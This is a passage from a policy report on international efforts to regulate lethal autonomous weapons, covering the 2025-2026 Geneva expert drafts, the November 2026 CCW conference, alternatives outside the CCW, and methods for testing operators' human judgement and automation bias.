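An agreement between states could hold rival armies to the same rule, whereas a supplier's ban covers only its own product and an act of Congress binds only American forces. With a shared rule, a careful army would have less reason to fear that its restraint helps the enemy. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the CCW in Geneva for more than ten years. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, met formally for 30 days to work on a draft known as the rolling text.

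### The draft of December 2025

As of 18 December 2025, the draft text of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) uses "must" or "prohibited" mainly where humanitarian law already imposes a duty. It uses the weaker "should" for measures on human control, testing and legal review. The table shows what the draft sets for all states and what it leaves open.

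| Subject | What the draft fixes | What each state decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Banned uses** | No use of weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, or whose effects a force cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires | Whether its own weapon falls under the ban |
| **Scale of an operation** | States should restrict it, for example in target types, duration, area and number of engagements | Every figure |
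| **Targets and place** | States should keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects | The size of the perimeter |
| **Changes during a mission** | The weapon should not significantly alter its mission parameters without a person | What counts as significant |
| **Stopping the weapon** | Someone should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should destroy or disable itself | How soon is "in time" |
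| **Legal review** | States should review new weapons, and modifications that significantly affect targeting | Who does the review, how, and whether to tell anyone |
| **Testing** | States should test, including in realistic simulations | The pass mark |
| **Investigation** | States must have "effective internal mechanisms" for incidents that may break humanitarian law | Who investigates and what to publish |

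Even when the Army's launcher-hunting drone searches 100 square kilometres for two hours, it has a perimeter, a time limit and one type of target, and it can attack only once because it destroys itself. Nobody can deactivate it under jamming, but the draft would accept a self-destruct timer instead. The Army could therefore claim to respect all these limits, as it could if the drone searched ten square kilometres or a thousand.

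The ban on weapons with unpredictable effects might be stricter. A commander who has no idea how many lorries in the area resemble launchers can hardly predict what the drone will hit. But the commander's own army would judge whether the estimate was good enough.

The limits on scale also predated the later draft. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* records that the experts agreed in May 2023 that states should limit target types and the duration and scope of operations. The later draft mostly added detail.

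The draft creates no outside reviewer, such as inspectors or a body to hear complaints, and does not require states to report to one another. It only encourages them to share their legal review practices, subject to military and commercial secrecy. By contrast, the CCW's amended protocol on landmines requires its members to report to one another every year.

The draft therefore covers only part of the first of the five standard-setting jobs, which is writing the standard. States would still approve and test their own weapons and investigate their own failures. They could also exempt themselves from any measure worded with "should". In *Box IV* (2026), Stop Killer Robots asked the experts to reword the section on review and testing so that its measures would become requirements.

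Even so, a state that followed the draft would have to set a maximum area and time for each weapon in advance, which the Pentagon's directive does not require. Lawyers and legislators in that country could then ask what the limits were.

### The changes of September 2026

The group's last session ran from 31 August to 4 September. On the Thursday, the chair presented a revised text without the paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. According to the United Nations transcript, some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. He had also shortened a paragraph near the end, apparently on accountability, so that it would not interfere "in internal matters". Switzerland warned that weakening the text further could put the whole package at risk.

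The text changed much more on the Friday, when American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of the Washington Post's report. The organisers had switched off the cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The two delegations each had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number in many other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, 谭 adds.

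The Post reported that the two countries had removed three safeguards: that weapons operate predictably and reliably, that their users consider ethics, and that people review targets identified by AI before a strike. Human Rights Watch (2026) confirms the first two deletions from the adopted report. It also finds that the report no longer refers to explainability, traceability, design or development, and that its scope narrowed from international law as a whole to humanitarian law.

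The third deletion is harder to confirm. Human Rights Watch does not mention it, and the December draft never explicitly required people to review each target. The closest clause called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. A later version may have been more specific. When governments met the following week to prepare for the review conference, Panama regretted that the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control, while Italy and the United States said that it did explain those concepts (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). All three could be right if the report kept a less detailed version of the guidance.

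The wording on predictability and reliability does not appear in the December draft, but the ICRC found it in the July 2026 version and urged governments to keep it. The two countries therefore undid an addition made that year. The references to ethics and to design and development were already in the December draft, so the adopted report is weaker than both drafts.

France listed other gaps in the adopted report: reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's changes to its own mission parameters, the technical side of testing, and accountability in practice. The December draft had covered each of these at least briefly. If the Army retrained its drone to recognise launchers under camouflage nets, other states would apparently have no agreed text in the adopted report to cite when asking for a new review. The United States said at the meeting that the group needed more time to settle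 when and how states should review modifications.

The report still affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also contains an agreed description of a lethal autonomous weapon, which states in the CCW had sought for years. The description covers a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by its operator. According to a United Nations transcript from the last day, the chair explained that the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A force could not exempt a drone by promising to use its autonomous mode only in emergencies.

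The chair also distinguished between a "specific group of targets", such as a formation that planners have identified, and a class of targets from which the weapon itself selects. This closely resembles the American distinction and leaves the same doubt about the scattered tank formation.

Sari (2026), in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that earlier drafts of the description covered only components "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the new wording requires only that they operate together. A sensor or analysis program that sometimes feeds targets to an autonomous weapon might then count as part of it and need a legal review. Sari thinks it unclear whether the experts intended this.

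Before joining the consensus, Türkiye stated for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard, and that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations. Under this much narrower interpretation, a government could accept the whole report without changing anything.

### Where governments stand

Support for a treaty grew quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Britain did not join them, according to *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, by the campaign group Article 36. A year later 76 states supported negotiations, including a majority of the CCW's members (70 of 128). By the middle of the November conference, Stop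 Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. That count may overstate support, because the group campaigns for a treaty and included states that were only open to negotiating one.

The leading advocates of a binding instrument were three Latin American countries (Brazil, Mexico and Panama), three European ones (Austria, Belgium and Ireland) and New Zealand. Austria argued in September that without common rules there would be "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine the law. It also argued that more discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Panama proposed that if governments merely extended the talks, the group should meet for at most five days. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding and voluntary parts.

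The United States praised the September report and asked for several more years of expert work, with more sessions, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Jurist reports that in November the United States favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. This position fits its domestic policy, since voluntary norms would let the Pentagon decide what level of human judgement is appropriate.

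Russia told the September meeting that existing law covers these weapons and that the weapons could make it easier to comply with that law. It agreed that people must control them but wanted the forms and methods of control "left up to states to decide". This is close to a defence of self-regulation as a principle. Russia also called the CCW the best possible forum and warned that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive.

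China supports further rules for new technologies within the CCW, as long as states agree on them by consensus. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined these narrowly. One criterion was that nobody could stop the weapon after launch, so the ban would permit nearly any drone with an abort command. China can therefore support such a ban without giving up much that its armed forces are likely to want.

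The ICRC wants stricter limits than those in any draft these governments have agreed on. It proposes banning autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine using such a weapon in realistic combat without a serious risk of attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire these weapons. Against objects, it would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The launcher-hunting drone could meet that rule because it looks for the vehicle and not for people, although it would kill the crew.

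These two rules are much more specific than the governments' wording, so a lawyer could apply them to a weapon's design without first deciding how much human judgement is enough. Neither the December draft nor the July draft banned weapons that target people, and the July draft also no longer included the limit on military targets.

### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty. In den Bosch said in March that states would realistically miss it, ThePrint reported. The remaining hope for 2026 was that the CCW's November review conference would order formal negotiations.

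Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. A clear majority nevertheless backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty, but the successive wordings that the article records support its account of the week:

- By Thursday evening, the text offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
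- On Friday afternoon, a new proposal mentioned a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain.
- At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates considered negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", by consensus.
- By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The Russian delegation reportedly insisted it had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The conference ended shortly before five on 21 November, when delegates settled for a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that the Guardian noted the result might have no legal force.

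The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward", and it does oblige the experts to produce a text. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Since the experts also work by consensus, a state that opposes a treaty can object to each paragraph and later to the instrument's legal form.

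### Consensus as a veto

Treaties normally bind only the states that join them, and even CCW members choose which of its protocols to accept. Russia could therefore have let other states write a protocol on autonomous weapons and then declined to join it. But the CCW makes decisions by consensus, so Russia could also stop them from writing one there.

Suppose five states are choosing a maximum search area. Four would accept any maximum of at least 10, 20, 50 and 100 square kilometres respectively (the figures are invented), and the fifth wants no maximum. The first three could outvote the others and set a maximum of 50 square kilometres. If the decision requires consensus, however, the fifth state can block any maximum by withholding its agreement. The state that wants the loosest limit will often be one that deploys these weapons or plans to, so consensus gives a deploying state much the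 same control over the international standard as it already has over its own.

Diplomats can still trade concessions, and few governments like to oppose a hundred others alone. In November, however, Russia had a little support, and the majority made most of the concessions. Each rewording was meant to win over two states that preferred no treaty to a weak one.

The best argument for consensus is that a rule matters most when it covers the armies that would otherwise break it. India told the September meeting that the CCW was the right forum because it includes the main military powers. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but also warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because separate forums could deepen divisions. The Geneva report is weak, but the United States and Russia accepted its statement that the law requires human control and judgement, so other governments can quote that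 statement to them.

CCW members have also agreed on a prohibition by consensus. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined that protocol. But armies had little need for blinding lasers and did not depend on them. Autonomous drones are attractive because they keep working when jamming cuts the link to an operator, so the states with the most drones have a reason to refuse strict limits.

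Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of members can call a conference on a new protocol. This would get around a dispute over the agenda. The conference would still have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which negotiators agreed by consensus, so a single state could probably still block it.

### A treaty outside the CCW

States have twice gone outside the CCW to write stronger rules. In 1996 its members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban in Ottawa in December 1997. In 2006 a CCW conference failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, and Norway then started a similar process that produced a ban in 2008. More than 160 states eventually joined the mine ban and more than 110 joined the cluster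 munitions ban, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither.

The UN General Assembly offers another route, because it decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international weapons sales. Supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed it and later announced that it would not become a party. On autonomous weapons, 166 states voted in December 2024 for an Assembly resolution that called for further consultations, so a majority for negotiations seems quite possible.

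A separate treaty could go well beyond the Geneva text. Its members could adopt the ICRC's ban on weapons that target people, set maximum search areas for different surroundings, require annual reports and appoint a panel to examine incidents. States outside the treaty could not delete these provisions on the last night of negotiations. Members could also tighten a numerical limit by majority vote as the technology changed, if they agreed to this procedure at the start.

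But the treaty might cover few of the forces that matter. Supporters would have to choose between strict rules and more members, since France, Britain and Japan stressed in September that the work should continue in the CCW. A government with autonomous air defences would insist on an exemption for them, and others would ask for their own. Løvold thinks states that want strong rules will now have to look outside the CCW. This seems right if they want the rules soon, although it is uncertain how many states would leave with them.

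Mines and cluster munitions were also easier to ban because they are recognisable objects whose stocks members could count and destroy. A limit on autonomy concerns how a force configures and uses a weapon, and a software update can change the configuration overnight. Campaigners could show photographs of people injured by mines months after a battle. Injuries from an autonomous drone look like those from any other drone, and only the attacker may know which kind it was.

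### Voluntary standards

Governments can also agree on standards that don't require ratification. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. The declaration covers legal reviews, testing, oversight by senior officials, training, and safeguards such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's own policy. Each state decides how to follow the declaration, and nobody checks whether it does.

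The international summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar statements. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, both the United States and China endorsed a general call to action. China did not endorse the more detailed document from the Seoul summit in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. Because no country had a veto, the others could still publish their text, but support from the countries with the most advanced military AI has declined.

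NATO adopted six principles for responsible military AI in 2021: lawfulness, accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias reduction. The United States therefore accepted explainability, traceability and reliability five years before it reportedly helped remove the same ideas from the Geneva report. The difference suggests that a government accepts a principle more readily when it shares it only with allies and can interpret it for itself, although American lawyers may have had technical objections to the Geneva wording.

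NATO may be able to turn its principles into technical standards because allies already use common ones to fight together. It could specify, for example, what an autonomous weapon must record about each target it selects. Members would have a practical reason to comply, since investigators from one country could then read the logs of another's drone after a joint operation. The alliance created a review board in 2022 to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. But its members decide by consensus, so a large ally could weaken this standard too.

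SIPRI (2025) argued that states may be missing an opportunity to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with the wider discussion of military AI. The connection would be useful for software that ranks targets for a staff officer. Voluntary declarations often cover military AI in general, so they can include this software without anyone having to decide whether it is part of a weapon.

### Influence on states that refuse to join

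The bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions seem to have made these weapons less acceptable when armies had alternatives, but had much less effect once a government thought it needed them. The United States never joined the mine ban, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, announced that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and the political climate. But the United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and approved sending anti-personnel mines in 2024. Several members of the treaties have since left because they fear a Russian attack.

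It is also hard to know how much restraint the treaties caused. American forces fought many of their wars after 1991 against insurgents, against whom long belts of mines would have been of little use. The drop in orders for cluster bombs may be partly due to better guided weapons.

The opponents' behaviour suggests that they expect a standard to affect them. Two governments assigned about 20 lawyers to edit a non-binding report for 15 hours, which they probably would not have done if they thought it harmless. Türkiye took care to deny that the report reflected customary law, which binds states even without a treaty because governments follow it as a legal duty. If enough states adopted a limit and treated it as law, courts and military lawyers might eventually apply it more widely. But a state that has objected persistently from the start can usually claim an exemption, so the United States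 and Russia have good reason to object now.

Allies may have more influence than customary law. For example, if Germany joined a treaty that limited searches to ten square kilometres, it could refuse to let American drones with larger search areas fly from bases on its territory. German officers might also have to leave a joint operation that used such drones. The Pentagon could find it simpler to adopt the limit for operations in Europe. But a large ally can also influence treaty members. The members of the cluster munitions treaty explicitly allowed joint operations with states that still use the weapons.

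Market pressure would probably be weaker for drones than for cluster bombs. A cluster bomb manufacturer that loses most of its customers may close the production line for everyone. Companies that want to sell drones to treaty members would build in the ten-kilometre limit, but they could still sell the Army the same aircraft with a different setting.

A legislature could adopt an international standard even if its country hadn't joined the agreement behind it. The Senate committee's draft relies on the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" partly because no widely accepted figure exists. If 70 states published a maximum search area and their forces managed to fight within it, an American senator could propose the same limit, and the Pentagon would have to explain why its own drones needed a larger area. This would work only with a rule as specific as a number, because adopting the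 phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" would leave the Pentagon as free as it is now.

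## How an outside body could test and inspect human judgement

An inspector can measure how large an area a drone searched and how long an operator looked at a target, but not whether the operator's judgement was "appropriate" or the control "meaningful". An outside standard-setter would have to replace these words with conditions that two inspectors would usually judge the same way from the same evidence. Four published proposals suggest possible conditions. They differ mainly in whether an inspector would examine the preparations for an attack, the decision to launch, the weapon's controls or the results.

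### Four definitions an inspector could use

*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a monograph from the US Army War College, concentrates on preparations for using an autonomous weapon. Deveraux found the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times in Directive 3000.09, but little about what a commander must do before using such a weapon. Under his proposal, operators would have to pass a course that includes simulated missions. Staff trained on the weapon would plan each attack, and a commander of suitable rank would authorise it. Completing this process would count as appropriate judgement. The staff would also fill in a checklist covering the flight path, the engagement area and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. Afterwards the unit would report on the mission, and any mishap could go into a database like the Pentagon's for aviation safety.

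An outside body could check nearly all of this from documents. But Deveraux opposes sweeping limits that ignore the situation, so the staff could write either 10 or 100 square kilometres on the checklist. One restriction he suggests would forbid attacks on wheeled military vehicles that are easily confused with civilian ones, which would rule out using the Army's launcher-hunting drone against launchers mounted on lorries. Elsewhere he imagines autonomous weapons searching for the distinctive features of a rocket pod, so someone would still have to decide how distinctive a launcher must be before a weapon may attack it.

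In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (CNAS, 2021), Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, focuses on the decision to launch. Under the sixth of his seven principles, a weapon meets the standard of appropriate human judgement if its attack is part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". The weapon can then finish the sequence without supervision, within authorised limits of time and space.

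Work's best example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it within seconds. Requiring a person to approve every attack would take 40 operators, and Work fears it would push commanders towards less precise weapons. His argument is good for a munition that falls for a few seconds onto vehicles a person has chosen, but much weaker for a drone that searches for two hours, because the facts behind the decision have more time to change.

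Work also describes a real weapon much like the launcher-hunting drone. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System to find ballistic missile launchers. It could search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and did well in tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders worried that the weapon would hit the wrong things, especially as the search grew larger or longer. Deveraux says cost and crude recognition software also helped keep such weapons from spreading at the time. Officials evidently had some idea of how large a search was too large, and a standard-setter could ask to see their analysis.

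The weapon's controls matter most to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, who adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person watches and can abort.
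5. A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after launch.

Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could agree to exceptions that depend on the mission, where it takes place and how the weapon works. Level 3 might be enough for a target that planners have already located, or for an attack in a desert or on the high seas once a person has confirmed that no civilians are there. Level 4 might be enough for a system that shoots down rockets aimed at an inhabited base. Loitering, swarming and learning are reasons for more control, because they make a weapon less predictable. Level 5 is never acceptable.

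These rules would forbid the drone's search mode everywhere, since nobody can approve or abort an attack once jamming has cut the link. An inspector could establish this from the design without assessing the operator's judgement. However, the Army would lose the drone whenever the enemy jams it, which is when the Army needs the search mode.

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that control is the right thing to demand. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she describes two disasters in which people were fully in control. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation found 130 human errors. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong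 coordinates and the reviewers missed the mistake.

Cummings would require certification at two points. A person would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions. The developers would then have to prove, in rigorous trials, that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end American weapons manufacturers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

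Cummings's standard depends on which people the weapon must outperform. A rested crew with clear video will make far fewer mistakes than a pilot with seconds to decide. Cummings also admitted that engineers did not know how to test learning systems for unexpected errors. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but it is still hard to predict how a system will fail in surroundings where it hasn't been tested.

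| Proposal | What the standard-setter writes down | What an inspector checks | The drone's search mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Deveraux** | Training, approving rank and a planning checklist | Certificates, orders and mission reports | Allowed, unless the launchers look too much like lorries |
| **CNAS** | What a commander must know, with limits on time and area | Whether the commander knew it at launch | Allowed |
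| **Amoroso and Tamburrini** | A level of control for each mission, place and type of weapon | Whether the weapon can attack without the required human action | Forbidden |
| **Cummings** | The human error rate to beat, and the proof required | Results of trials | Allowed if the drone beats people |

A standard-setter could combine parts of all four. It could add figures to the limits listed in the Geneva rolling text. For example, a rule for the launcher-hunting drone might set a maximum area of ten square kilometres, require an operator to approve each launcher on live video, and cap the number of targets an operator may review in an hour. It might also require operators to reject at least 99% of the lorries that testers show them. These figures are open to dispute, but an inspector could check whether the Army had complied with them.

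### Why approval does not prove judgement

At levels 2 and 3, an inspector can confirm that the weapon will not fire until somebody presses a button, but that person may press it out of habit rather than after thinking hard about the target. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's answer. In one form, people overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it. In the other, they follow the machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it.

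In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that was usually right, and everyone could see instruments that were always right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended something the instruments showed to be wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time.

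Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than soldiers, but professional pilots made similar mistakes in other experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers are similar, a short introductory course might make operators trust AI more without making them much better at spotting its errors. An outside body should therefore test operators after their training instead of accepting a certificate as proof.

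In 2003, operators of American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq mistakenly shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite these cases as a tragic example of automation bias.

A more recent case shows how an error can reach the person who approves an operation. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined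 public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.

Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and called off the operation. One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Central Command did not immediately comment either.

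If the account is right, human review eventually worked, but only because someone went back to the original evidence. A commander who read the finished report carefully would have seen a familiar format and no obvious sign that a chatbot had guessed. According to Schuler's summary, the military and intelligence agencies also have no single standard for verifying AI-generated material.

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. This may be too confident, since nobody knows what the analyst would have concluded without the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources. A standard could require every report to list its original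 evidence and mark any step that software performed. An inspector could then check whether the person who approved an operation had opened the evidence or only read the summary.

Keating also cites *+972 Magazine*'s reports that Israeli personnel early in the Gaza war often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. One of the magazine's sources described spending about 20 seconds on each target. The Israeli military replied that its analysts had to examine every target independently. Approval records alone could not settle this dispute, because a 99% approval rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that operators are not checking its proposals at all.

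An outside body could test operators' judgement by planting false targets. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. Testers could mix pictures of lorries into the target proposals that drone operators see and count how many the operators approve. Doing this during real operations would be too dangerous, because a fault might lead to a real strike. But operators could review replayed data during exercises, ideally without knowing which sessions are being scored.

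### Five reviewers and 600 targets

If software proposes 600 targets an hour and five people split the reviews without taking breaks, each person reviews 120 targets an hour and has 30 seconds for each. In general, the seconds available for each review equal 3,600 times the number of reviewers, divided by the number of reviews per hour.

The illustrative model from earlier assumed that 37% of the expected harm remains after 30 seconds of review. If the share of wrong targets that reviewers miss follows the same curve, reviewers who have 30 seconds would miss 37% of them.

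| Arrangement | Time for each review | Wrong targets still approved |
|---|---|---|
| Five reviewers, one for each target | 30 seconds | 37% |
| The same, with ten minutes' rest an hour | 25 seconds | 43% |
| Five reviewers, two for each target | 15 seconds | 37% |
| Ten reviewers, one for each target | 60 seconds | 14% |

Requiring two approvals without adding to the five reviewers halves the time for each review. Each reviewer then misses 61% of the wrong targets, and both miss 37% if their mistakes are independent. But both would probably look at the same picture and the same AI-written summary, so they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the result would be worse than with one reviewer. A rule that required two approvals without limiting the workload could therefore do harm.

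Suppose that 5% of the proposals are wrong, or 30 an hour. Under the first arrangement, reviewers would check every proposal and still approve 11 of the wrong ones each hour. Giving each proposal the 62-second review from the earlier model would take 11 reviewers. With only five, the Army would have to slow the software to about 290 targets an hour to keep reviews that long. A limit on the number of targets per reviewer would force the Army to make this choice openly.

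More time does not guarantee better judgement, though. Keating reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, an average of about 42 an hour. Five reviewers could have spent seven minutes on each target, but they would still have seen an outdated record for the one at Minab. Palantir has since changed its software to re-examine the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target. A workload limit needs to be paired with a rule on how recent the evidence must be.

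### How many trials would be enough

Testers also need to know how many planted targets to use. Suppose the rule is that operators may approve fewer than 1% of the wrong targets they see. In each trial an operator sees one wrong target, such as a lorry that resembles a launcher, and approving it counts as an error.

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of completing *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − p)^n. Operators with an error rate of exactly 1% therefore have a 0.99^n chance of a perfect score. The testers want this chance to be below 5%, so that an inadequate team will rarely pass by luck. That takes 299 trials, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, with the same 95% confidence, takes 2,995 trials without an error. The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the permitted error rate.

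These figures apply only if the operators make no errors. If they make one, they need 473 trials to demonstrate an error rate below 1%. Good teams would also often fail the test. Operators with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, have only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. A longer test that allowed a few errors would pass good teams more often and be just as strict with bad ones.

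A force could also keep trying until it passed. Operators with an error rate of 1% have about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. The outside body would have to register each test before it starts and count the failures, which is difficult if the force runs the tests itself and reports only favourable results.

The standard must also specify what the percentage refers to. If operators approve 1% of the wrong targets they see, and 5% of the software's proposals are wrong, only about one approved target in 1,900 is wrong. If the software gets worse and half its proposals are wrong, the figure rises to about one in 100, even though the operators are just as careful. Someone should therefore measure the software's error rate as well as the operators'.

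### How good results can mislead

Operators who saw only wrong targets would soon learn to reject everything. If the 299 wrong targets made up 5% of a realistic mix of wrong and valid targets, the test would need 5,980 proposals. At 30 seconds a proposal, that is about ten hours of work for each of five reviewers. Testing to the 0.1% standard would take each reviewer about 100 hours.

Including a higher share of wrong targets would make the test cheaper, but it would overstate how well the operators perform. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for particular objects in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Drone operators who find most of the planted lorries in a test where half the targets are wrong may miss many more when wrong targets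 are rare.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers show the same lorry from 299 angles, they learn little about how operators would judge a fire engine. If one tired operator does half the trials, the results depend heavily on that person's performance. Trials should cover different vehicles, weather, terrain and crews, and testers should report the results for each, because an overall rate below 1% could hide a rate of 10% in snow.

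Operators who know they are taking a test will probably concentrate harder than they do weeks into a war, when they are short of sleep and may be under fire. The enemy will also try to deceive the software in ways the testers did not think of. Testers therefore need to run trials under stress, with an opposing team that tries to fool the system, and check the results against what happens in real operations.

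Even in a realistic trial, the testers know which targets are wrong, an advantage they would not have in war. But if they had scored a trial against the outdated record of the Minab school, they would have marked approval of the strike as correct. The outside body needs its own evidence of what each target is, such as recent images or reports from investigators who visit the site.

Governments could build common trials from a collection of scenarios that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in June 2026. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes possible uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, in wars between states and wars involving armed groups. Each scenario comes with questions about compliance with humanitarian law, according to an earlier announcement (UNIDIR, 2026).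 The collection's purposes include training legal advisers, supporting weapons reviews and stress-testing policies on human control and judgement.

The scenarios offer no legal conclusions, so they have no pass marks. That probably makes them easier for rival governments to accept, and Persi Paoli and colleagues hope that states will use them to compare how they interpret the law. For example, officials from several countries could each decide how long a drone may search in the same scenario, and the spread of their answers would show how much they disagree about "appropriate" judgement. To use the scenarios as a test, an outside body would have to add figures and keep some variations secret, because a force could train its crews and software for the published ones.

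### Why autonomy is hard to inspect

An inspector who walked around the launcher-hunting drone would see the same wings, camera and warhead whether or not it had a search mode. The Army could also switch that mode on within minutes of the inspector leaving.

Engineers who read a weapon's software can usually find the code that waits for an operator's approval, but it is much harder to predict from a trained neural network's millions of parameters which lorries it will mistake for launchers. The inspector must also know that the software being examined is the same as the software installed in the weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini would include verification and transparency in any treaty but do not explain how either would work.

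An outside body could use inspectors with security clearances, records that reveal tampering, and new tests after software updates. Each covers some gaps that the others leave.

### Inspectors with clearances

Inspectors with security clearances could examine the drone's settings, talk to its operators and watch an exercise. They could also cut the video link without warning and see what the drone does. If it returns to base, the search mode was off in that configuration. They could compare the operators' training with what the Army described when it applied for approval. The Pentagon's testing office could do some of this work if it had the staff.

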